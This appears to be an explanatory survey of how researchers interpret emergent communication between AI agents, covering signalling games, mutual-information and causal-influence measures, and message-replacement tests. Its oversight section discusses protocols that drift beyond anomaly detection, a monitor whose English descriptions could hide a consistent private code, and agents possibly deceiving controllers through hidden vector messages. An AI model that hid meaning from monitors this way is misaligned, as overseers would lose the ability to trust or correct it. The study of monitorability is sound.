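# Interpreting emergent communication between AI agents without attributing intent

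## What is an emergent protocol, and what does interpreting one involve?

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies signals nobody designed. Two or more agents (programs that take in observations and choose outputs) are given a task that goes better if they share information. At first, their symbols have no meaning or rules of use. After many rounds of training, particular symbols reliably occur in particular situations, and the agents that receive them respond consistently. The agent that produces a message is the sender and the agent that gets it is the receiver, though one agent may be both. The protocol is the whole pattern of which messages are sent in which situations and how receivers respond. It is emergent because it arises from training or repeated interaction rather than from a designer's specification.

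The field grew quickly from 2016, when researchers began using deep neural networks as the agents. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications, most of which study fully cooperative settings, where all the agents share one reward. Only one has agents compete with no common goal. This skew makes sense because an agent that does well without communicating has no pressure to learn to communicate. As a result, though, most of what researchers know about emergent protocols comes from agents with nothing to gain by misleading each other.

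### The signalling game

The basic design goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* defended the idea that meaning can rest on convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a convention in Lewis's sense as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It persists because nobody gains by abandoning it while everyone else sticks to it.

Lewis's game has one sender and one receiver. In each round, as Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Signals*, nature picks a state of the world at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Exactly one act is correct for each state, and both players get the same positive payoff if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise.

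Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, use Lewis's own illustration, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church sees which way the British army is coming and hangs one lantern for land or two for sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the matching defence. The sexton's rule maps states to signs, and Revere's maps signs to acts. Neither can do better by changing only his own rule, so the pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for the sexton to hang one lantern whatever happens and for Revere to ignore it and choose whichever defence works best overall, since again neither gains by changing alone.

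If both men reverse the code, so that two lanterns mean land and one means sea, the payoffs stay the same, as Skyrms points out. This symmetry makes the signals conventional. It is also the interpreter's basic problem, because an interpreter cannot tell from a complete record of wins and losses which code the players were using.

Lewis took the players to be rational and to have many beliefs about each other. Skyrms showed that neither assumption is necessary. Suppose there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender has an urn for each state, with coloured balls standing for the signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls standing for the acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the signal or performs the act it stands for. If the act is correct, each player adds another ball of the same colour to the urn they drew from. Skyrms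 cites a proof that this rule alone leads to a perfect signalling system with probability one. Barrett (2006) showed that with more than two states, the same kind of learning can settle into pooling, where the signals don't distinguish some of the states.

### How neural networks learn a protocol

Most work with neural networks uses a version of Lewis's game called the referential game, in which the receiver has to pick out a target from a set of candidates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built an influential one from photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars. A round goes like this:

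1. The game draws two photographs of different kinds of thing and marks one as the target.
2. The sender gets both photographs and the information about which is the target.
3. The sender chooses one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The receiver gets the same two photographs in random order, plus the symbol, and points to one of them.
5. If the receiver points to the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

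The reward is the only teaching signal. Both networks start with no settled use for any symbol, and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule, adjusts their weights so that choices followed by a reward become more likely. This is much like adding balls to urns, except that a network can apply what it has learned to photographs it has not seen before. Training is difficult because both networks have to learn at once. If the sender produces a sensible message but the receiver does not yet respond to it correctly, there is no reward, and the sender becomes less likely to send that message again.

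In the basic game, Lazaridou and colleagues' agents reached 99 or 100% success in all eight configurations. One sender used 58 different symbols, while four others used only 2. In a later survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe a replication in which agents trained on the photographs played nearly as well when the experimenters replaced the photographs with blobs of random visual noise, so the agents' symbols probably did not name objects such as cats and cars.

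Researchers have since varied the game in many ways. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the sender's input from the message. The one-shot referential game is still a standard benchmark, and *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses it with messages several symbols long.

Two design choices matter a lot for interpretation. One is whether messages are discrete symbols or continuous vectors (lists of real numbers). In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues compared a method of each kind. With their discrete method, each agent learns from reward and treats the others as part of its environment. With their continuous method, agents exchange real numbers during training, and the receiver's error flows back through the channel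 into the sender's network. This directly corrects the sender's message, so the sender depends less on trial and error. After training, the system rounds the numbers to bits. The continuous method generally learned better, but Lazaridou and Baroni note that a continuous channel effectively fuses the agents into one large network, with the message as another internal layer. Discrete messages are also easier to study because an interpreter can list and count them. With vectors, the interpreter must first work out which numerical differences matter.

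The other choice is whether the agents only signal or also act in some environment. Foerster and colleagues tested their methods on a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can see the bulb, switch it on or off, and announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The team wins if the announcement is true and loses if it is false. With three prisoners, the agents learned to use the bulb to record whether one or two of them had already been there. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls tasks of this kind situated and pure signalling tasks non-situated. In a referential game, the receiver can identify the target only from the message, so success above chance is good evidence that the receiver is using information in the message. In a situated task, one team may outscore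 another simply because its members act better.

### Two protocols with the same score

Even when agents communicate successfully, some questions about their protocol remain open. In a small example, a sender uses two symbols to describe each of four equally likely objects.

| Object | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ba |
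| Blue square | bb | ab |

Every object has its own message in both protocols, so a receiver that has learned the right table picks the right object every time. The second symbol gives the shape in both, but the protocols encode colour differently. In Protocol 1, the first symbol alone gives the colour. In Protocol 2, the colour is red if the two symbols match and blue if they differ.

Information theory can quantify this. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and is defined as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ for outcomes with probabilities $p_i$. For four equally likely objects it is 2 bits, or two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Mutual information, $I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M)$, is the average amount by which learning $M$ reduces the entropy of $X$. Under either protocol, the whole message identifies the object, so the mutual information between them is 2 bits. Colour has an entropy of 1 bit.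 The first symbol carries all of that bit in Protocol 1 but none of it in Protocol 2, where an initial "a" is equally likely to come with a red circle or a blue square.

Mutual information measures how strongly messages and events are associated in a record. It does not show how changing a message would affect the receiver. That takes an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the message, holds everything else fixed and observes what the receiver does. Mutual information can be high even when changing the message has no effect, and low even when it does.

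Suppose a receiver only has to report the object's colour, and it uses its own camera and ignores the sender. Under Protocol 1, the first symbol and the receiver's report share 1 bit of mutual information because both depend on the object's colour. If the experimenter flips that symbol, the report changes in 0 of the 4 cases. Lowe and colleagues found something close to this in trained agents, whose messages carried information about their senders' next actions but had no effect on the other agent.

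Conversely, when the receiver in Protocol 2 relies on the message, flipping the first symbol changes the colour of its choice in 4 of 4 cases, although that symbol by itself carries 0 bits about colour. For example, changing "aa" to "ba" makes the receiver pick the blue circle instead of the red one, and changing "bb" to "ab" makes it pick the blue square instead of the red one. An interpreter who looked only at correlations between single symbols and colours would have dismissed the first symbol as irrelevant to colour.

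Real agents can achieve a perfect score together and still differ in how they use their signals. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of simple learners play a two-state signalling game from separate environments. The sender could not see what the receiver did, and neither knew which act suited which state. Across 1,000 runs, the pairs reached the maximum reward, but in about half of the episodes the receiver's act differed from the one the sender would have chosen if it had received the same signal. In the fully mismatched runs, a signal had opposite uses depending on which agent sent it. This did not lower the reward until a third agent joined. Average reward then fell, and after another 10,000 episodes it had recovered to only 0.80. Groups that started with three agents, all playing with one another, almost always ended up with a shared code.

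### Three kinds of claim

Somebody who looks at Protocol 1 and announces that "ba" means "blue circle" could be claiming any of three things.

The claim that "ba" means "blue circle" may be about information, that when the sender emits "ba", the object is a blue circle. A record of objects and messages is enough to check that. Or it may be about effects, that getting "ba" makes the receiver pick the blue circle, and checking that takes an intervention. Or it may be about intention, that the sender produces "ba" to get the receiver to pick the blue circle, or to believe that there is one. This last reading is closest to how people ordinarily talk about each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains that the philosopher Paul Grice analysed what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions.

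Skyrms has a neat case in which information and success come apart. Imagine a sender that uses a different signal for every state and a receiver that responds to each signal with a different act, always the wrong one. The signals carry as much information as they possibly could about the state, and as much as they could about the coming act, and the players earn nothing. One might think that explaining what has gone wrong requires saying what the sender intended. Skyrms argues that it doesn't: since the players have a common interest, it is enough to compare the receiver's act with what it would have done if it had seen the state directly. (Whether information and effects together amount to content is a further question, on which philosophers disagree.)

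Researchers also use the word "intent" where they haven't measured any. Kondylidis and colleagues call their comparison between the sender's and receiver's responses "intent met". It is a good measure of whether two agents use a signal in the same way, but a pair of lookup tables or Skyrms's urns could also be scored on it, so a high score is no evidence of intention in Grice's sense. Skyrms allows that the "state" a sender observes in a signalling game could be what it wants to communicate, but the model works just as well for senders that have no wants.

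### Why overseers should care which claim they are making

Lowe and colleagues gave human monitoring as one reason to measure emergent communication, since people who understood the agents' messages would find it easier to detect faults. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, work through a hypothetical scenario in which agents that balance an electricity grid develop their own protocol. Security software often looks for departures from normal traffic, and a protocol that keeps drifting leaves it without a stable idea of normal. Although the scenario is hypothetical, the opacity it relies on does occur in laboratory systems. It can also arise in agents that already have a human language, and *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines how such agents can develop variants that outsiders struggle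 to interpret.

The problem remains when messages are in plain English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies a monitoring tool in which one language model describes another model's internal activity in English and a third tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. Developers judge such tools by how good the reconstruction is, but the paper proves that a good score does not guarantee that the English is true. As in the lantern example, the describing model could consistently swap its words and the reconstructing model could undo the swap. The score would stay the same, but a human would read false claims. In tests on two models, a language-model judge that read the descriptions was only modestly better than its baseline at telling true accounts from closely matched false ones, while the same judge did almost perfectly when it read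 the original conversation. The paper proves that a private code of this kind is possible, but such a code did not explain the gap in these tests.

In the grid example, an operator might notice that one agent sends "bb" shortly before a battery disconnects. If "bb" only carries information about a voltage drop, the operator can use it as an extra sensor, but blocking it would not prevent the disconnection. If "bb" causes the disconnection, blocking it would keep the battery connected, which could help or do serious harm. If the sender is using "bb" to deceive the battery's controller, the operator has reason to distrust everything else that agent sends. A log of past traffic could support the first conclusion and a controlled test could support the second, but neither would be enough to establish deception.

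## Are the messages being used at all?

Finding out whether agents use their messages takes two tests, one for each end of the channel. In the terms of Lowe and colleagues, an agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour. To state the second condition exactly, write $\pi(o, m)$ for the receiver's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions) when it observes $o$ and gets message $m$. There is positive listening if, for some message that another agent sends,

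$$\lVert \pi(o, m) - \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) \rVert_\tau > 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message made of zeros, and the left-hand side measures how much the receiver's expected behaviour differs between the two cases.

Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents with a channel will meet both definitions to some degree. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) makes the second one stricter by counting how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. Suppose a receiver has ten possible messages and reacts only to number 7. Its sensitivity is 9 when it gets number 7, because any of the other nine would have led to a different action, and 1 when it gets any other message, because only number 7 would have changed what it did.

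Lowe and colleagues trained agents that sent informative messages nobody used, even though an agent gains nothing by sending them. Most of the measures then in common use would have missed that the messages went unused.

### Measures of signalling

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured speaker consistency (SC), which is how reliably an agent's message goes with its own next action. They scaled it to run from 0 to 1. Lowe and colleagues use the plain mutual information:

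$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The term $p(a,m)$ is the proportion of episodes in which the agent sends $m$ and then takes action $a$. SC helps identify agents whose messages indicate what they will do next. It can miss a lookout that stays put and reports what it sees, because those reports are unrelated to the lookout's own next move.

Context independence (CI) compares messages with concepts in the input, such as a colour or a number. For each concept $c$ in a set $C$, the experimenter finds the message $m^c$ that points to it most strongly, then calculates

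$$CI = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(m^c \mid c)\; p(c \mid m^c).$$

A sender that always uses "a" for red and "b" for blue scores 1. If it alternates between "a" and "d" for red, then $p(m^c \mid c)$ for red drops to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.75, although every message still identifies the colour. Synonyms therefore lower CI. Computing CI also requires a list of concepts chosen in advance.

Some researchers also measure the entropy of a sender's messages for a given input. Low entropy means that the sender responds to that input consistently, but a sender that always sends the same symbol also has the lowest possible entropy.

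### Measures of listening

The most common test is to train agents with and without a channel and compare their rewards. If the channel raises the reward, the messages are almost certainly changing behaviour in a useful way, which is good evidence of both signalling and listening. The absence of a gain is much weaker evidence that the messages are unused, because agents might use them to reach a result they could also have reached through a fixed convention.

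Instantaneous coordination (IC), another measure from Jaques and colleagues, uses the same formula as SC but replaces the sender's next action with the receiver's. Its weakness is that it averages over situations. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a sender that truthfully announces its action in a game whose payoffs change every round. The receiver picks the best reply, which is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2. Over many rounds, both replies follow each announcement equally often, so IC is 0 even though the receiver uses every message.

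Lowe and colleagues list a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is sufficient only if nothing else connects the message to the receiver's action. In the earlier colour example, the receiver with its own camera would score a full bit while ignoring the sender. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict a receiver's actions from the messages it got, and treated high accuracy as strong positive listening. This measure has the same problem. Their agents earned much more reward with a channel than without one, so the messages were probably useful, but the classifier's accuracy could not establish that.

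The terms have also changed meaning. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "positive listening" for the reward gained when communication is on, and "speaker consistency" for the similarity between messages about the same type of event. A speaker consistency of 0.5 in that paper could mean something quite different from a 0.5 reported by Lowe and colleagues.

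The causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids the camera problem by intervening on the message. The one-step version in Lowe and colleagues works like this:

1. Set the total to 0, and repeat the steps below for each of $T$ test games.
2. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation, $o_1$ for the receiver and $o_2$ for the sender.
3. Take each possible message $m_j$ in turn. Read the probability that the sender would send it in this game, $p(m_j) = \pi_2(m_j \mid o_2)$, from the sender's network.
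4. Feed $m_j$ to the receiver without changing its observation, and read the probability of each action, $p(a \mid m_j) = \pi_1(a \mid o_1, m_j)$. This is the intervention.
5. Multiply the two to get the joint probability, $p(a, m_j) = p(a \mid m_j)\,p(m_j)$.
6. Add the joint probabilities over all messages to get $p(a)$, the receiver's average behaviour in this game.
7. For each message and each action, work out $\log\frac{p(a \mid m_j)}{p(a)}$, which is 0 if the message makes no difference to that action. Weight it by the joint probability from step 5, divide by $T$ and add the result to the total.

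Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the receiver takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Its average probability of taking action 1 is 0.5, and CIC is 0.37 in natural logarithms. CIC would be 0 if the receiver ignored the message and 0.69, the logarithm of 2, if it followed the message perfectly. Because CIC is calculated separately for each game, a receiver that responds to the same message differently in different games still counts as listening.

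Step 3 gives CIC a weakness too. If the sender is certain to send one message in a given game, only that message has any weight. Then $p(a)$ equals $p(a \mid m_j)$, the logarithm is 0, and the game adds nothing to CIC, even if the receiver would have responded strongly to a different message. By this formula, the lantern code that Paul Revere relied on has a CIC of 0, because the sexton always hangs the right number of lanterns. Giving every message equal weight solves the problem, but it means testing messages that the sender would never send in that situation.

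### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

The experiment by Lowe and colleagues uses matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Both agents see the full table, and their interests only partly overlap. One agent, chosen at random, sends a message. The other sees it and replies, and then both act at once. Sending a message carries no penalty. The tables are 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages.

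When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to signal. They usually settled on one action each, or cycled through their actions if one player's gain was the other's loss. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random every round, which makes the other player harder to predict and so should make messages more valuable. The agents began to signal, and by the standards of the time this looked like communication. In the 2×2 games, SC was about 0.2, against 0.001 for random messages, and CI was 0.408, against 0.137. A plot of one pair's choices also showed an agent clearly signalling its next action.

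Changing the message had almost no effect on the receivers. The causal influence of communication (CIC), which measures this effect, was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the 2×2 test games, 97.9% of the 4×4 games and 99.9% of the 8×8 games.

These CIC values are reported on a scale that starts above 0. The minimum values are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. The algorithm as printed gives 0 when messages have no effect, so the reported values seem to contain an extra constant. A stray factor of the number of messages inside the logarithm would produce exactly this constant. The average of 1.408 in the 2×2 games is only 0.022 above the minimum of 1.386, while a receiver with two actions could reach 0.693 above it.

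A second test does not depend on CIC. Lowe and colleagues retrained the agents, replacing each message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The sent messages could not help either agent, so training did not reward making them informative. Still, SC between the sent message and the sender's action barely changed.

| Training condition | SC, 2×2 | SC, 4×4 | SC, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
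| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and messaging | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Rewards barely changed either. In the 2×2 games they averaged 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The last two rows of the table point to the cause. Each agent had a single network whose final shared layer fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To choose the right action, the network has to represent its inputs in that layer so that a linear rule can separate the "action 1" cases from the "action 2" cases. The message output also applies a linear rule to that layer, so it tends to separate the cases in a similar way, even if its weights are random.

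In a simplified version, the shared layer is one number, +1 when the agent is about to take action 1 and −1 when it is about to take action 2. Two symbols have random weights of 0.3 and −0.2, and the agent sends the symbol with the higher score, which is its weight times the layer's value. At +1 the scores are 0.3 and −0.2, so the agent sends the first symbol. At −1 they are −0.3 and 0.2, so it sends the second. The message now predicts the action perfectly, although the agent was not trained to make it do so. When actions and messages come from separate networks, the message output does not use this layer, and most of the SC disappears.

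The receivers had little to gain from using the messages, even as accidental clues to the opponent's action. Lowe and colleagues tested this by training small networks, called probes, to predict that action. The probes did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information the message could provide.

The same pattern appeared when the agents could remember the previous five rounds. Lowe and colleagues suspect that it can arise wherever actions and messages share layers, as in many reinforcement learning systems, though they don't claim that it will be common. Checking the weights on the message input doesn't settle whether the receiver is listening. If those weights are all 0, it cannot be, but in these agents they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs.

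### Influence as a training reward

Jaques and colleagues used causal influence to train agents as well as to study them. An agent $k$ earns an extra reward at time $t$ when its previous message shifts what the other agents do:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\!\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\;\big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\right]$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. The first distribution is agent $j$'s behaviour given the actual message and its situation $s_t^j$. The second is its behaviour averaged over the messages $k$ might have sent. The average of this reward over many situations equals the mutual information between message and action, so the reward is closely related to CIC.

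Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward on groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose messages, while the part that chose actions learned only from the reward for apples. They argue that this makes manipulation unlikely, since a receiver can ignore a message and will learn to follow it only if doing so increases its own reward.

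For most of training, groups with the influence reward collected more than groups that had a channel but no such reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message output no reward for apples. IC was close to 0 without the influence reward. With the reward, IC was high only when influence was at or above its average, and influence exceeded that average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. A test that averages over whole episodes could easily miss listening that happens this rarely.

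Agents that were influenced more also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. It is suggestive, but better learning alone could have produced both more apples and more responsive policies.

The method did not work everywhere. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) had a sender look at a handwritten digit and send one of 20 symbols to a receiver, which saw a second digit and had to give the sum. In 50 runs with an influence reward, the agents never learned to use the channel, and they did no better without the reward. Eccles and colleagues' explanation is that, for a fixed receiver, the symbol with the greatest impact does not depend on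 the sender's digit, so a sender can maximise its influence without telling the receiver anything.

Eccles and colleagues had much more success with separate training incentives for the two sides. One rewarded senders for using different messages in different situations, and the other rewarded receivers for acting differently after different messages. Useful communication developed in 98% of runs with the sender incentive, 88% with the receiver incentive and all runs with both. But they point out that most ways of satisfying these incentives do not help with the task. Once a system has been trained on a measure of signalling or listening, a high score on that measure is poor evidence that its messages are useful, so the experimenter needs to check the reward or some other outcome.

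### Effects that appear later

One-step CIC, IC and the influence reward all measure the response at the next opportunity to act, so they can miss later effects. A message such as "the treasure is in the fourth tunnel" might change nothing until the receiver reaches a junction twenty steps later, and a message several symbols long might have no effect until the last symbol arrives.

Eccles and colleagues extended CIC by comparing the receiver's current policy, given everything it has seen, with its policy given the same history minus all the messages:

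$$CIC(x_t) = D_{KL}\!\left[\,\pi(a_t \mid x_t)\;\big\|\;\bar{\pi}(a_t \mid x'_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the full history and $x'_t$ is the history without messages. To estimate $\bar{\pi}$, Eccles and colleagues run the receiver's policy network through the same history with zeros in place of every message, and train its output to predict the choices it makes when it gets the messages. The comparison can therefore detect that an old message still affects the current action, but it doesn't identify which message was responsible. For complex environments, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's policy and following the receiver's behaviour for a fixed period after each.

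An experimenter can also measure a delayed outcome directly. In a game called Treasure Hunt, one agent can see which of four tunnels holds treasure but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. In a typical pair, one symbol went with treasure in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After 100 steps, Eccles and colleagues replaced all the sender's messages with that symbol. The receiver reached the rightmost tunnel after 36.1 steps on average, compared with 100.6 with the normal messages. Sending a symbol for a different tunnel would have been a useful further check, because the normal messages often directed the receiver to other tunnels, which by itself would delay its arrival.

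Agents can also signal outside the channel. In a version of Cleanup with no messages, Jaques and colleagues trained one agent to influence the others through its movements. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement indicated to a neighbour that there were apples beyond the neighbour's view. Blocking every explicit message would not have interrupted this signal.

### Replacing whole messages

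The simplest perturbation test is to remove the message and see whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues warn against doing this to agents trained with a channel, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to the message's content.

For example, a network often receives a symbol as a list of numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a receiver has the same weight, 0.5, on every position. Every symbol then adds 0.5 to its calculations, and the rest of the network adjusts to that constant. Replacing the message with zeros removes the 0.5 and may change the action. The receiver would then count as listening under the formal definition, which compares messages with a blank, even though the choice of symbol never affects its action. To measure what a channel contributes, Lowe and colleagues recommend training a new set of agents without one.

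Other replacements give the receiver something closer to what it is used to. Scrambling substitutes a random symbol, which the receiver has probably seen before, though perhaps less often or in different circumstances. Swapping substitutes a real message from another episode. This breaks the connection between the message and the current situation but, as the 2026 audit notes, keeps the distribution of messages intact. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* compares swapping to activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what effect it has. The combination of message and situation can still be unfamiliar, though, if a receiver looking at a red object gets a message it has only seen alongside blue ones.

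Replacing a message with one the sender might have sent in the same situation, as CIC does, avoids odd combinations of message and situation. But if the sender always sends the same message in that situation, the replacement is identical to the original, and the test can't show whether the message is used.

### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers now run these tests on language models, including models that exchange internal vectors instead of text. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained one diffusion language model to send four vectors to another. Diffusion language models revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. The training specified what the vectors should convey, so the code was not emergent, but the test would work equally well on an emergent code.

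| Task | No message | Correct message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookup facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Code lookup, with a query and a reply | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the science task, each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer a multiple-choice question. Removing the message lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while swapping it for a wrong one lowered it by 34. The 34-point drop, which Gazzaev and colleagues call the effect of content, shows that the receiver was sensitive to which message it got. It doesn't measure the benefit of communicating, because 25.8 of those points are the harm that a wrong message did compared with silence.

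A channel can also have a small overall effect because two larger effects nearly cancel. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted positive signalling, positive listening and CIC to models that pass on their stored internal states. Their listening measure compares the correct message with no message, and their CIC measure compares it with a message from another example. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on arithmetic word problems, adding the channel lowered accuracy by only 1.00 point. A message from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the correct message raised accuracy by 5.17 points. An experimenter who looked only at the total would have concluded that the receiver ignored the channel.

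Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On the word problems, the sender's message was no better than the receiver's own (an estimated 2 points worse, with a margin of error that included 0). The receiver was using the content, but apparently did not need another agent to supply it. The samples were small (100 problems for this model), and the two component effects were reversed in a model twice the size, so the method is more informative than any single number here.

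Language models also change their answers for trivial reasons. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) measured this by giving a receiver a message written for a different question. This changed between 4.01% and 29.77% of its answers, depending on the set-up. Reordering the answer options changed between 6.69% and 75.20%. So if a message changes 20% of answers, that is not evidence that the receiver used what the message said, unless an irrelevant message changes clearly fewer.

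Random messages can affect cooperation. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange only numbers before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two copies of Mistral Large with cooperative personalities received random numbers from outside, their cooperation rate in that game was about 0.6, compared with at least 0.85 in the other conditions.

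To test whether receivers responded to particular numbers, Buscemi and colleagues measured the mutual information between an agent's action and the most common number in the message it received. They compared this with its value after shuffling messages between runs. Actions depended on numbers that the other agent had written, but not on random ones in single-round games. This is evidence of listening, but it isn't conclusive, because the second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. If the first agent's own message influenced its action, that action could correlate with the reply even if the agent never used the reply.

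More detailed replacements can distinguish different ways a receiver uses a message. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* compares six conditions, including one with only the sender's facts and reasoning and another with only its suggested answer. A receiver that changes its answer just as often when given only the suggested answer may be copying it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* includes conditions in which the words stay the same but the prompt attributes them to the other player, which tests whether the apparent speaker matters.

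The direction of a change is often better evidence than its size. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines receivers that would have answered correctly on their own. Wrong messages changed their answers in up to 32% of cases, and in 94% of the harmful cases the study audited, the receiver gave the sender's wrong answer. General confusion would have spread the errors over other answers too. Gazzaev and colleagues got an even clearer result in their code-lookup task. When they changed one entry in the sender's table, the receiver gave the new code every time, although it had never seen the table and the message was a set of vectors that no human could read.

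## What do the messages refer to?

Once an experimenter knows that a receiver is using messages, they can use a grounding test to look for the objects, properties or situations each message is tied to. The weakest grounding tests only involve counting which symbols occur with which objects. In the strongest, the experimenter changes one property of what the sender sees and checks whether the message changes.

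### Counting symbols and objects

The simplest test is to tabulate how often the sender used each symbol for each kind of object. Lazaridou and colleagues analysed their photograph game this way. Their 463 kinds of object belong to 20 broader categories, such as weapons and mammals. They grouped the kinds by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then measured the purity of the groups, which is the proportion of members that belong to their group's most common category. A group of bayonets, guns and cows has a purity of two thirds, because two of its three members are weapons.

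Purity tends to go up as a sender uses more symbols, and it would be 100% if every kind of thing had its own symbol. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compared each score with the score after reassigning the symbols at random. The sender that used 58 symbols had a purity of 46%, against 19% by chance. The senders that used two symbols reached only 19 to 21%, but this was 15 points above chance. Their two symbols seemed to separate living from non-living things, though imperfectly. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols probably captured general properties of the objects.

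They also changed the game to encourage this, giving the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of thing. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so the details of a particular photograph would no longer help. Purity rose by 4 to 7 points in all four set-ups they tested with and without the change. But the chance level rose too, and the margin above chance shrank in three of the four, so the purity scores are weak evidence that the change worked.

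Purity gives one number for a whole protocol. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the association between one symbol $s$ and one attribute $a$:

$$PMI(s,a) = \log_2 \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s)\,p(a)}$$

Suppose 20% of targets are dogs, the sender uses symbol 7 in 10% of rounds, and 8% of rounds have both a dog and symbol 7. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in only 2% of rounds. The actual rate is four times that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative PMI means the two coincide less often than expected by chance. Ordinary mutual information is the average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs. PMI is unreliable for rare events. If a sender uses a symbol once in 1,000 rounds, and that is also the only round with a pelican, the PMI between the symbol and pelicans is almost 10 bits.

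Neither measure can distinguish a name for an object from a signal for something that tends to occur with the object. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that two symbols might be enough to win the photograph game if the agents compared, say, average pixel intensity in patches of the two images. For example, a sender could use symbol 1 when the target is the brighter photograph and symbol 2 when it is the darker one. Polar bears would usually get symbol 1 and black cats symbol 2. A table of symbols and animals would show a real association, although the sender had only compared brightness.

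### Predicting the situation from the message

PMI between single symbols and colours also misses codes like Protocol 2 from the earlier example, where colour depends on whether the two symbols match. To detect such codes, an analyst can train a probe, or classifier, to predict a property from the whole message, then test it on unseen messages. A small neural network could learn the matching rule, but a linear classifier that adds up a contribution from each symbol could not. If a probe succeeds, the information is in the messages, though the receiver may not be using it.

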